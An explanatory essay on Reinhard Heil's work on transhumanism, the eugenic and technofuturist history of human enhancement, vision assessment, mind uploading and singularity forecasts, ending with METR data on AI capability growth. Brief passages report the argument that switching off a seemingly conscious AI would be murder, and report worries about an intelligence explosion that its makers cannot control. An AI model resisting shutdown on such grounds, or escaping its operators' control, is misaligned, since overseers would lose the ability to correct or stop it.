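# Reinhard Heil on transhumanism, human enhancement and singularity narratives

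## Who Reinhard Heil is and how technology assessment studies visions of the future

Reinhard Heil is a philosopher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Heil studies ideas about humanity's far future, such as improved humans, minds copied into computers and machines more intelligent than any person, and examines how these ideas affect politics and science today, whether or not they come true.

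Heil has published on the subject since about 2010, when Heil edited a German volume on human enhancement with Christopher Coenen, Stefan Gammel and Andreas Woyke. The entry *Heil, Reinhard* in IxTheo, a bibliography for theology and religious studies, links Heil to the Technical University of Darmstadt as well as to ITAS. At ITAS, Heil belongs to a group that has worked on visions of the future since 2012, and co-wrote *Vision Assessment* (2022), a German book on the group's method, with Frey, Dobroc and four others. From 2020 to 2025 Heil led ITAS's *Social trust in learning systems*, a project on public trust in AI whose second phase dealt with regulation, disinformation and automation.

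### The main terms

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. Mali, Coenen and Weinhardt (2013), in *Transhumanism*, count death, ageing and disease among those limits, and note that transhumanists tend to see their movement as the rightful successor to humanism and the Enlightenment. Some writers use "posthumanism" to mean transhumanism itself, or a future in which enhanced humans or AI have taken humanity's place. Others, many of them in cultural studies, use it to mean a critique of humanism that treats ideas such as the autonomous individual as obsolete, or as having always been illusions.

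In *Die Verbesserung des Menschen*, Heil (2019) defines human enhancement as attempts to raise human abilities above their "natural" level or to give people new ones. A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The singularity is the supposed point after which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of lasting and severe damage to humanity's potential.

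### What technology assessment does, and where it struggles

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible consequences of technologies, meant to inform politics and the public. Its clients are often parliaments. ITAS runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which carries out studies that the Bundestag commissions. Coenen, a political scientist at ITAS and Heil's frequent co-author, has also advised the European Parliament, according to the profile *Christopher Coenen* by ZKM, an arts centre in Karlsruhe.

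Researchers can measure emissions, count jobs or interview users when a technology is already in use, but emerging fields give them much less to study. In the introduction to the 2022 volume, Heil and five co-authors write that people ascribe great transformative power to such fields although most applications are far off, and sometimes nobody knows whether the technology can work at all.

Tiny robots that copy themselves were a staple of the early debate on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). No expert could show whether such robots would ever exist. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) distinguishes physical possibility, which covers everything the laws of nature do not rule out, from technical possibility, which covers what people can build. Visions of this kind conflate the two. Something can easily be physically possible even though no one knows a way to build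 it.

TA's natural response was a "reality check" against current science. Heil and his co-authors report in the introduction that this achieved little, because many of the narratives were too futuristic and too vague to check. The visions still gave scientists, companies and politicians a common language for arguing about nanotechnology's promise and dangers, and those arguments affected funding, investment and public acceptance. The visions could have these effects without anyone believing literally in the robots. Their vagueness helped, since each party could read its own interests into them. Frey and colleagues cite case studies as evidence here, several of them by ITAS staff. Case studies can trace this kind of influence without measuring its size.

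### What nanotechnology taught the assessors

Coenen (2014) argues in *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* that TA has to engage with transhumanism because the movement helped to shape the fields that TA must assess. Nanotechnology is the main case. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word with *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes molecular machines that make almost anything from common materials, without labour or ecological harm, and medical advances that begin an era of indefinite lifespans around 2040. Drexler also described a disaster called "grey goo", in which uncontrolled self-copying robots destroy everything. These ideas influenced academic and political debate until the end of the 1990s. The nanotechnology community then pushed Drexler out, especially after Bill Joy's alarmed essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*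 (2000).

The visions persisted in an American initiative on "converging technologies", meaning the merger of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The science manager Mike Roco and the transhumanist William Bainbridge started it in the early 2000s, and the institutions that launched or supported it included the National Science Foundation, the Department of Commerce and the military research agency DARPA. Key figures in the initiative condemned Drexler's ideas, yet participants in its first workshop seriously discussed uploading human minds to computers.

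TAB began a nanotechnology study for the Bundestag in 2001. Its director, Herbert Paschen, put the visions in a separate chapter from the state of research and applications. The report, published in 2004, advised readers not to let scepticism about Drexler obscure the far-reaching hopes that more respectable players were also spreading. For Coenen, the episode discredited the cliché of an irrational public facing rational scientists. Coenen argues that public debate is well protected against unscientific hostility to technology but poorly protected against technological promises of salvation.

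Coenen documents people, sponsors and texts closely enough to establish that transhumanists were present in American research policy, but it is harder to show that they influenced it. Coenen, who worked on the TAB study, is also not neutral, since the article calls the transhumanism of some bioethicists "deeply misanthropic, even malign". Mali and colleagues report dissent at a symposium that ITAS hosted in 2013. Elena Simakova held that transhumanism was far from the real agendas of corporations. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, questioned whether anyone should take the transhumanist imagination seriously at that stage, and the discussion turned to neglected problems such as global poverty. Coenen can at least point to Google in response to Simakova, because the inventor and transhumanist Ray Kurzweil had taken a leading role in AI there.

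### Vision assessment step by step

Armin Grunwald, the director of ITAS, established vision assessment at the institute in the early 2000s. At first it meant examining the meanings that people attach to a future technology, together with the factual and moral assumptions behind them, and then following how politics and the public handled the vision. Researchers found that this told them too little about effects. In 2014 ITAS therefore began a basic research project, out of which came a list of four functions that a vision can have in practice:

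- It links present and future, by turning an imagined future into tasks for today.
- It serves as a medium in which people with different interests can argue.
- It makes cooperation possible. In field trials of smart electricity grids, participants with very different skills used the vision as a common point of reference.
- It activates people, as in FabLabs (open workshops for digital manufacturing), where visions motivated those involved.

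Schneider (2023) and other members of the project team turned the approach into a working guide, with questions for analysing a vision, evaluating it and designing alternatives. Much of the analysis concerns what a vision assumes, where it comes from, who uses it and for what, and what it leaves out.

Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity, which *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made popular, is a useful example. Someone checking whether it is true would look at trends in computing and the performance of AI systems, but vision assessment does not start with that evidence.

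It first examines the assumptions behind a vision. Kurzweil's argument relies on growth curves that extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to technology as a whole. Nordmann objects that Moore's law held partly because the chip industry used it as a roadmap, so it is a poor model for a universal law of history. Kurzweil also expects the universe to "wake up" once intelligence has saturated its matter and energy, and describes the result as close to God. Treating this as a goal is a value judgment, which readers can reject even if they accept all his growth curves.

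The assessor studies a vision's origins by looking for precursors. Coenen finds hopes for a universe filled with human or posthuman intelligence in British writing from long before the computer, which shows that the hope did not arise from the computing data now offered to support it.

Technology companies and investors also use these visions. Intel gave its 2008 developer forum the title "Countdown to the Singularity". The story is clearly useful to a chip maker because it makes humanity's future depend on faster chips. Bill Gates praised Kurzweil's forecasting of AI on the book's cover, and the investor Peter Thiel has given money to representatives of transhumanism. At the 2013 symposium, Gregg Zachary called Kurzweil a "circus act designed to stimulate an appetite for more production".

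Choice is the main thing the story leaves out. Laura Cabrera, who had spent time at Singularity University, told the same symposium that visionary engineers do a service by drawing attention to a possible future, but promote it as the only desirable one. Schneider's guide accordingly includes questions about who takes part in the discussion, who does not, and which alternatives exist. These questions matter because, according to the 2022 introduction by Heil and his co-authors, experts, politicians, business associations and consultancies have far greater means of spreading their visions of the future than civil society groups do.

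These findings don't establish whether a singularity will happen, because a forecast can serve a sponsor's interests or affect a research budget whether or not it is accurate.

Members of the ITAS group do not fully agree on how much weight to give to whether a vision is realistic. Alexandra Hausstein, in a chapter of the 2022 volume, writes that vision assessment does not assess whether particular futures are feasible or desirable. In the introduction, Heil, Hausstein and their co-authors call a realistic evaluation indispensable but insufficient, and Schneider's guide lists plausibility as one of its criteria. The introduction's position is better, because a parliament deciding on funding or safety rules needs to know how likely the envisioned development is, and it cannot learn this from an account of who profits from the story.

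Heil and his co-authors also concede that anyone who analyses a vision helps to shape it, and they want to use that influence to make debates about the future more democratic. The same scrutiny therefore applies to the assessors, since they too have a view of which futures deserve discussion.

### Speculative ethics and its defenders

Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, wrote the best-known attack on what his paper calls speculative ethics, moral debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were already on its way. He objects to sentences that begin with an "if" nobody can vouch for and end with a "then" presented as needing attention now. He thanks both Heil and Coenen for comments on the paper.

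Life extension shows the slide most clearly. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to killing. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder. This turns a remote possibility into a present duty, although nobody has shown that the research can succeed.

Nordmann has three complaints about this. First, such debate rests on credulity, because it reverses the burden of proof. With global warming, the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible before discussing what to do, whereas sceptics about enhancement have to justify refusing to prepare for something no one can demonstrate. Second, it wastes ethical concern, which is scarce. Ethicists debate machines that read thoughts while deep-brain stimulation already alters mood and movement in patients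 and "smart" environments full of sensors are under construction. Third, Nordmann holds that the questions make no sense. Nobody can say what a better human being would be as a whole, so the debaters break people into traits such as strength, memory or lifespan and imagine increasing each one.

The criticism applies to opponents of enhancement as much as to its advocates, since both make the imagined future seem more credible by arguing over it. Nordmann accepts that philosophers may use the scenarios as thought experiments, provided they do not mistake them for foresight. An ethics of real technologies should begin with vision assessment and ask why anyone ought to accept a given promise now.

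Other ethicists have replied that ignoring unlikely but grave possibilities also has drawbacks. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning multiplies a harm by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, compared with 500 for a 50 per cent chance of an accident that kills a thousand. People who considered only likely scenarios would give all their attention to the accident. These ethicists treat likelihood as one consideration among several and would direct attention to where it protects the most of what people value.

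The reply defeats the case for a blanket ban on speculation, but it does not answer Nordmann's point about evidence. The calculation needs a probability, and there may be no defensible one for a vision that nobody can prove or refute. If the possible harm is the end of humanity, a guessed probability of one in a million can outweigh almost any present concern, and so can a guess a hundred times smaller. This problem is most acute for existential risk from AI, the subject of a review of 81 papers that Heil and colleagues published in 2026.

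Later progress in AI has weakened one of Nordmann's own examples. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years, since nobody could rule it out. Nordmann treated this as a typical slide from uncertainty to urgency about something that "remains incredible". Less than twenty years later, AI systems do work that was science fiction when Nordmann wrote. Bostrom's inference may still have been weak, but a field that had strictly followed Nordmann's advice would have started thinking about such machines very late.

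In a chapter on "explorative nanophilosophy", Grunwald takes a position between the two camps. Grunwald argues that speculative scenarios deserve study, but that the first task is the epistemological one of establishing what is known about them and how well. Grunwald does not count this as applied ethics, which can guide action only when its subject is reasonably well established.

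## The 2013 essay with Christopher Coenen on eugenics and human enhancement

Heil and Coenen (2013), in *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur* ("Futures of Human Nature"), trace the idea of improving human beings from nineteenth-century Britain to present-day transhumanism. They distinguish two traditions that developed in parallel. Eugenicists tried to improve a population by influencing who has children. Their ideal was the perfect human being, with existing abilities at their natural maximum. Proponents of what Heil and Coenen call technofuturism wanted to use science to rebuild the body and eventually leave human nature behind. Both groups assumed that humanity must take charge of its own biological future.

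### Eugenics and the fear of decline

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus warned that population would double about every 25 years and outrun the food supply. By the middle of the nineteenth century the birth rate was falling, and historians still do not know exactly why. In France it fell long before industrialisation, so industry cannot be the main cause. People stopped fearing overpopulation and began to fear underpopulation, which contemporaries called "race suicide".

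The British worried that Germans and colonised peoples were having more children than they were. Many were even more alarmed by the difference in birth rates between classes at home. The better-off married less often and had smaller families, while the poor supposedly had many children. Because eugenicists believed that social position was largely inherited, they concluded that the nation was degenerating.

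Positive eugenics urged the middle and upper classes to have more children. Negative eugenics sought to limit births among the lower classes through health certificates, segregation and sterilisation. Its main target was the "feebleminded", a label vague enough to stigmatise whole sections of society. Many eugenicists opposed welfare because they thought it helped the "unfit" to reproduce, and most condemned war because it killed the fittest men. Worries about birth rates led France to introduce a special tax on unmarried people and childless couples in 1920, and Italy to adopt similar rules in 1926.

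Anthropologists disputed the science at the time, and Catholic theologians attacked the world view behind it. Heil and Coenen see the eugenicists' own social prejudices in these early attempts to apply biology to society. They add that present-day bioethics and visions of saving the world through synthetic biology have a similar problem, but they support this only by citing one symposium statement from 2007.

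### From Reade to Bernal

Earlier utopias, such as Francis Bacon's *Nova Atlantis* (1627), already included longer lives and greater abilities, but not the replacement of the human body with something better. That idea came after evolutionary theorists had argued that humans descended from animals, which some writers found embarrassing, and after astronomers had described a universe for which the body seemed badly equipped.

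Heil and Coenen begin the British line with *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872) by Winwood Reade, a writer and traveller in Africa who corresponded with Darwin. Reade claims that people already despise the animal bodies they "wear", and expects science to transform those bodies by means nobody can yet guess. He predicts that humanity will then travel from sun to sun, invent immortality and finally manufacture worlds. Reade calls this work "the Sacred Cause". His admirers included Cecil Rhodes, Winston Churchill and W. E. B. Du Bois.

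H. G. Wells was another of them, and he brought the vision closer to established science. In a 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution, he argued that evolution had come too far to end with humanity, and that our descendants would one day stand on the earth as on a footstool and reach out laughing among the stars. Coenen (2015), in *The earth as our footstool*, places such visions in a British conflict between defenders of Christianity and traditional society and their socialist or technocratic opponents. Wells was a trained biologist who also supported eugenics, so one person could easily belong to both traditions.

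Reade and Wells said little about how people would rebuild the body. Two leading scientists, both communists, supplied more detail in the 1920s. J. B. S. Haldane introduced the idea of ectogenesis, the conception and growth of children outside the body, which Aldous Huxley borrowed for *Brave New World* (1932). Haldane thought mostly in terms of very slow biological change. Heil and Coenen regard the physicist J. D. Bernal as the real founder of today's technofuturism because of his essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929).

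In Bernal's future, life begins outside the womb. For up to 120 years people devote themselves to dancing, poetry and sex. Surgeons then turn each of them into a "mechanical man", a brain in a cylinder with artificial limbs, extra senses and the power to operate distant machines. Electrical connections join the brains into "compound minds". When a brain begins to die after some centuries, a new one takes over the contents of its consciousness, so the members feel immortal. Artefacts gradually replace the remaining biological parts, while the members come to know everything about one another and feel ecstatically that they are one being. People who refuse this stay behind in a traditional utopia, a "human zoo" that the new civilisation secretly supervises from space. The others spread through the universe, shed the last of their biology and eventually control the cosmos. Bernal presented this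 sequence as evolution continuing on its usual course.

Heil had already written about these scientists in a chapter of the 2010 volume on human enhancement. Coenen, Gammel and colleagues (2010) summarise his thesis in the volume's introduction, *Die Debatte über »Human Enhancement«*, as the claim that the current debate largely reproduces what Bernal, Haldane and Julian Huxley worked out in Britain between the wars. Heil calls both the old and the new expectations "Baconian" and finds that little has changed except the social setting and the available technology. The thesis fits hopes about the body better than it fits machine superintelligence, because Bernal's machines house and extend human minds, and none of them surpasses its makers.

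### Julian Huxley and the return of eugenics

The biologist Julian Huxley, Aldous's brother, belonged to both traditions. According to an essay in Seen & Unseen on transhumanism's eugenic past, he was the first director-general of UNESCO and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 1957 he proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. In the passage, which Puzio quotes in *Zwischen Ent- und Begrenzung*, Huxley describes "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

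Huxley's phrase does not fit neatly into Heil and Coenen's scheme, because a person who remains human while realising new possibilities is closer to the eugenic ideal of perfection than to a brain in a cylinder. Puzio, following the philosopher Janina Loh, distinguishes transhumanism, which aims to transform human beings, from "technological posthumanism", which aims to supersede the species, for instance by uploading minds to computers. Heil and Coenen, by contrast, count uploading as one of transhumanism's leading visions. Their distinction between perfecting and overcoming human nature is useful, but it does not cleanly separate transhumanism from eugenics, because transhumanism includes both aims.

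In 1962 Huxley and Haldane attended "Man and His Future", a London symposium organised by the CIBA Foundation. Younger geneticists such as Francis Crick and Joshua Lederberg also took part. They discussed eugenic measures and technical alterations of human nature with a technocratic ease that Heil and Coenen find disconcerting. The prospect of genetic engineering had started a new eugenic debate, which overlapped with technofuturism at the symposium.

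State eugenics programmes have since ended. "Liberal eugenics", which the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends, rejects state interference and coercion and relies on people's wish to improve themselves and their children. Heil and Coenen add that social pressure to perform also motivates people. Most transhumanists agree with the liberal eugenicists on this point. They claim a right to enhancement for every individual and distance themselves from all negative eugenics.

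Bernal had imagined a collective, and Heil returned to this contrast in a 2018 chapter on Bernal, Huxley, the futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In their editors' introduction to *Designobjekt Mensch*, Göcke and Meier-Hamidi (2018) report Heil's finding that many current transhumanist claims date from the early twentieth century. The earlier thinkers, however, thought critically about society as a whole and wanted to change it, whereas present-day transhumanists often seek only the individual's well-being within society as it is. This qualifies the 2010 thesis, since on Heil's account the later movement dropped much of the original programme.

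### Fukuyama, Habermas and a transhumanist reply

The essay discusses two critics who defend human nature against such plans. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's "most dangerous idea". (Heil and Coenen cite his 2002 book for the phrase, while Dreher (2023), in *Organisation und Ideologie des Transhumanismus*, traces it to a 2004 text.) Fukuyama argues that unaltered human nature is the basis of all personal rights. Once some people leave it behind, he argues, it is no longer true that all are born equal, and society breaks down. But people already differ greatly in strength and intelligence without losing their equal rights. Fukuyama therefore has to explain why an engineered difference would be worse than a natural one.

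The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that to be a person in the full sense, someone must be able to regard their life history as their own and answer for it. He thinks this depends on chance in conception. If parents select a child's traits, the child's life has a co-author who made lasting decisions before the child could object, and parent and child no longer face each other as equals. He therefore rejects enhancement through the germline, the genetic material that passes to later generations, but accepts clearly therapeutic interventions.

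The philosopher Sorgner (2015) gives a transhumanist reply in *The Future of Education*. Sorgner argues that parents also shape children through upbringing, before the children can decide for themselves, so anyone who approves of education has a reason to approve of genetic enhancement. Habermas holds that people can later undo the effects of education but not a genetic change. Sorgner disputes both claims. A treatment that silences genes could in principle let an adult change an eye colour that the parents had chosen, and Aristotle held that nobody can shed a settled character once it has formed.

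Eye colour is an easy case, but Habermas's worry concerns traits such as talent or temperament, which develop over many years. Switching off a gene in adulthood would not give anyone the childhood they would otherwise have had. Sorgner has a stronger argument about education, since a child drilled for the concert stage from the age of three cannot get those years back either. This weakens Habermas's sharp contrast, but someone could equally conclude that the drilling is wrong, so it does not show that enhancement is acceptable.

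### What the ethical debate leaves out

Heil and Coenen do not decide between these positions. They complain that the booming ethical debate about enhancement is of little use to technology assessment. Much of it is speculative ethics in Nordmann's sense, and it mostly ignores research on eugenics and technofuturism.

The editors of the 2010 volume had already criticised the debate for becoming more "ethicised" as it lost its history. They argued that the umbrella term "human enhancement" itself does harm, because it groups very different fields of research into one supposed phenomenon, which people then discuss in the abstract. History appears mainly as decoration, for example in countless allusions to *Brave New World*. The same volume includes an essay by Nordmann on D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, whose heroine turns away from the transhumanist ideas of interwar Britain. Nordmann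 wants any history of the "New Man" to include such opposing voices.

Heil and Coenen also argue, following Grunwald, that the enhancement debate is a proxy for a debate about tendencies in capitalism, above all the drift towards a society of constant performance improvement. When people focus on what individuals may do to their bodies and minds, they overlook other options. For instance, an employer with exhausted staff could shorten the working day instead of tolerating stimulants.

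This diagnosis is convincing for stimulants and other means of getting through more work, but it explains much less about the hope for immortality or the conquest of space. Reade wanted both in 1872, and Bernal, a communist, wanted them later, so the history recounted in the essay shows that these hopes do not depend on present-day working life.

Heil and Coenen therefore argue that a vision assessment of enhancement must look beyond single drugs or implants. It has to draw on history, philosophical anthropology and social theory, which are marginal in everyday technology assessment (TA), and examine how people use transhumanist visions strategically in research policy. They admit that this also means confronting TA's own past, because Wells, Haldane, Huxley and Bernal helped prepare the way for scientific forecasting, modern research policy and the study of science. These writers even practised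 an early kind of TA, for example when they examined how scientific progress would change warfare. Heil and Coenen conclude that TA must recognise an extreme, technocratic faith in progress as part of its early history.

### What an origin can show

That admission shows why an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true or good. If descent from Bernal discredited transhumanism, it would discredit technology assessment as well.

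Heil and Coenen consider it problematic to call earlier authors "predecessors", because those authors wrote under other social and technical conditions, but they still consider it legitimate to speak of continuity in this case. Their evidence is strongest for the early steps, where they can name who influenced whom, from Reade to Wells and from Wells to Haldane and Bernal. It is weaker after Bernal, whose ideas travelled by "more or less tortuous paths" through admirers in science and science fiction. The scene that formed from the 1970s followed him "knowingly or unknowingly", but someone who follows Bernal unknowingly may simply have had a similar idea. The link to eugenics is weaker again, since the essay describes eugenics as close to technofuturism but not as its origin. Huxley and the 1962 symposium are evidence of personal contact and shared interests, but they don't establish that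 technofuturism descended from eugenics.

Sorgner's article also gives a transhumanist answer to the charge of eugenics. In bioethics, "enhancement" presupposes a liberal order in which people decide for themselves or parents decide for their children, so the term does not cover what the Nazi state did. Sorgner suspects that critics prefer "eugenics" for its ugly associations, and concedes that advocates prefer "enhancement" because hardly anyone can object to making people better.

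The difference between coercion and choice is morally very important, since forced sterilisation was the worst of what eugenicists did. But a definition cannot guarantee that choices stay free. If employers and schools reward the same few traits, millions of parents may select for them without any law requiring it. The history of eugenics shows how readily educated people mistook the habits of their own class for biological quality. This is a reason to ask who decides what counts as "better" today, though the answer has to come from evidence about the present.

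### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and AGI

The best-known recent argument of this type concerns the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. In 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the ideologies behind this race. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's institute DAIR, summarises their thesis that the values motivating much of this race come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, classism and ableism therefore remain widespread in the movement.

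The acronym TESCREAL covers transhumanism and six other currents. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds and settlement in space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI. The rationalist community is devoted to clear thinking, and the effective altruist community to doing the most good. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises a paper in which Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. The second arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. All seven currents supposedly go back to the first wave through transhumanism and inherited an obsession with IQ from it.

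Heil and Coenen tell a similar story to Gebru and Torres, but they date the new eugenic debate to the early 1960s, some thirty years before Gebru and Torres's second wave. They also separate technofuturism from eugenics, whereas Gebru and Torres treat transhumanism as a form of eugenics. This separation fits the history, because Reade was already writing about new bodies and space travel before Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Bernal's line of thought, with its artificial bodies and networked minds, is also a more obvious ancestor of AGI than eugenics is.

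Besides intellectual ancestry, Gebru and Torres cite offensive statements by leading figures and support for Charles Murray, an author known for his claims about race and intelligence. This evidence counts against the people involved whatever their intellectual forebears believed, but it does not automatically apply to everyone labelled TESCREAL. In a reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley argue from common assumptions, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AGI do not share these ideologies, which makes it harder to tell how much the ideologies drive the work.

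Researchers continue to build on the genealogy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to argue that the AI safety movement promises to liberate humanity while its idea of the human being leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) recommends separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, so that critics can reject the conception attacked as TESCREAL and work out a better one. Gebru and Torres's practical proposal can likewise be judged without the history, because it rests on a claim about engineering. They argue that developers should build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

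## Heil on the singularity and uncontrollable AI, 2019 to 2024

In *Die Verbesserung des Menschen* (2019), Heil extended his account to thinking machines. Half of the article deals with human enhancement and half with what he calls postbiology. It appeared in a German journal of pastoral theology, in an issue on a 2017 congress about the digital transformation.

### Narrow and wide enhancement

Heil defines enhancement narrowly, as raising abilities above their natural level or adding new ones. Many advocates prefer a broad concept, in which enhancement continues what people have done since they first wore clothes and used tools. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to transhumanism, counts any attempt to overcome the body's current limits as enhancement, even if the result stays within the existing human range. Its examples include cosmetic surgery, assisted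 reproduction, genetic testing of embryos and neural implants.

Advocates mostly use the wide concept of enhancement against people who, like Fukuyama and Habermas, think human nature must not be altered. If humans have always altered themselves, the latest alterations seem to continue an old practice. Heil finds this argument understandable but of little use for judging a particular technology. If it is natural for humans to reshape their bodies, critics cannot cite human nature against an intervention, but the intervention may still be harmful or unfair. A face-lift and a brain implant both count as enhancement under this concept, but a regulator learns nothing about the risks of either from the shared label.

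Heil uses the narrow concept to sort the examples. Students and employees take the medicines Ritalin and modafinil to concentrate or put off sleep. It is doubtful how well most such drugs work in healthy people, and even when they work, Heil sees no performance beyond what human nature allows. Doping differs because the hormone EPO produces blood values that, according to Heil, nobody can reach naturally, and anabolic steroids can build more muscle than normal training. In 2019 he found physical enhancement of this kind only in sport.

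Cochlear implants fall on the border between therapy and enhancement because they restore hearing but can also extend it in certain ranges. Cyborgs belong somewhere between enhancement and postbiology. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960 for a human body adapted to space by built-in technical components. Members of a Berlin cyborg association have experimented with magnets in their fingertips and radio chips under the skin. Heil calls this fairly playful, but regards brain-computer interfaces and nerve-controlled prostheses as possible first steps towards postbiology. He concludes that most existing techniques still perfect human nature rather than overcome it.

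The sorting depends on whether "natural level" means one person's limits or those of the species. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, an Olympic champion in the 1960s, had an inherited mutation that gave him unusually many red blood cells. A rival who reached the same count with EPO would have exceeded their own natural level but not humanity's.

### Uploaded minds

In the article, postbiology can mean either that people leave their own biology behind, as in Bernal's vision, or that humanity hands evolution over to its machines.

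The best-known plan for leaving biology behind is mind uploading. Heil takes his scenarios from *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who believed that a person's identity depends on structure and not on material. Whoever moved the structure to another carrier would therefore move the person, which Moravec called a transmigration of souls. He described several ways to do it:

- A machine removes the brain layer by layer, analyses each layer and reproduces its functions on a computer.
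- A high-resolution scanner captures the whole brain in one stroke, which kills the patient.
- Nobody touches the brain. Observers record the person's genotype, life story and behaviour as completely as possible, and after the person's death a program built from these data takes over their life in a mechanical body.

More recent scenarios rely on better magnetic resonance imaging to copy a mind without destroying the brain. The attraction is a kind of immortality through backups. If someone died, a stored copy could run on new hardware, missing only the memories formed since the last backup.

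According to Heil, all such scenarios assume that consciousness consists entirely of information and is located in the brain. Moravec's plan to rebuild a person from records does not fit this analysis well, because it doesn't involve examining the brain. It requires the bolder assumption that a person's behaviour and genes contain everything that matters about their mind.

The patient might not survive even if both of Heil's assumptions are true. Suppose a scanner copies someone's mind and leaves the brain intact. The original person wakes up in the clinic, still mortal, while the copy begins a separate life. The copying process is the same if the scanner destroys the brain, but nobody is left to point out the difference. The promise of immortality therefore also depends on Moravec's theory of identity, which no brain scan could confirm.

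### Machine successors

The other kind of postbiology needs no human minds. In an article that Heil dates to 1963, the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far exceed any human's intellectual abilities. Designing machines is one of those abilities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and thought it would be humanity's last invention.

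Good knew that the machine might be dangerous if its makers could not control it. Yet he opened the article by asserting that human survival depended on building it early. Heil finds no justification for this claim in the text. Later believers in the singularity took up the problem of control under the name "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe, useful and unable to turn against its creators.

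The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the singularity in 1993 as a point where old models fail and "a new reality rules", and he expected the human era to end there. Heil reads Vinge as having remained sceptical that AI could develop this far, and contrasts him with Kurzweil, who is certain that the singularity must come. Heil overstates the contrast, because although Vinge did consider that the singularity might never happen, the abstract of his 1993 paper predicts the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

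Vinge and Kurzweil differ more clearly on what comes after the singularity. Vinge regarded it as a limit to prediction, while Kurzweil describes the world beyond it and believes the universe is destined to awaken. This reminds Heil of Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who believed that evolution was moving towards a final spiritual unity.

According to Heil, Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to pick out and order relevant information, so he does not simply equate it with computing power. His books still give Heil the impression that faster computers will solve every problem. Kurzweil also thinks that nobody can establish for certain whether a system is conscious. He concludes that people should treat anything that behaves as if it were conscious as conscious, and that switching it off would be murder.

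### The verdict of 2019

Heil ends the article by criticising the question of whether AIs could take over the world as conscious entities, or even replace humanity. He calls it academic in the rather bad sense of the word and says it hides the relevant questions about existing "weak" AI and its ability to learn. He expects that completely overcoming human nature will remain a vision for a long time, if not forever. In his view, debate about the consequences of future technologies should keep to those with some likelihood of being realised and, above all, should not lose sight of the problems that established technologies already cause.

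The word "conscious" narrows the verdict more than Heil acknowledges. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, but it doesn't require the machine to feel or experience anything. Someone could dismiss all speculation about machine consciousness and still worry about a very capable system that its operators cannot stop.

The verdict also dates from a time when AI could do far less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It was around an hour in March 2025, so the trend implies that the best models of early 2019 could handle tasks of a few seconds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues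 (2026) updated METR's figures with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The mechanism that Good described has also begun to operate in a modest form. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly,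 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubled pace is also far from an explosion, which would require each generation of AI to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

Models do less well when answers can't be checked automatically. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of them good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's.

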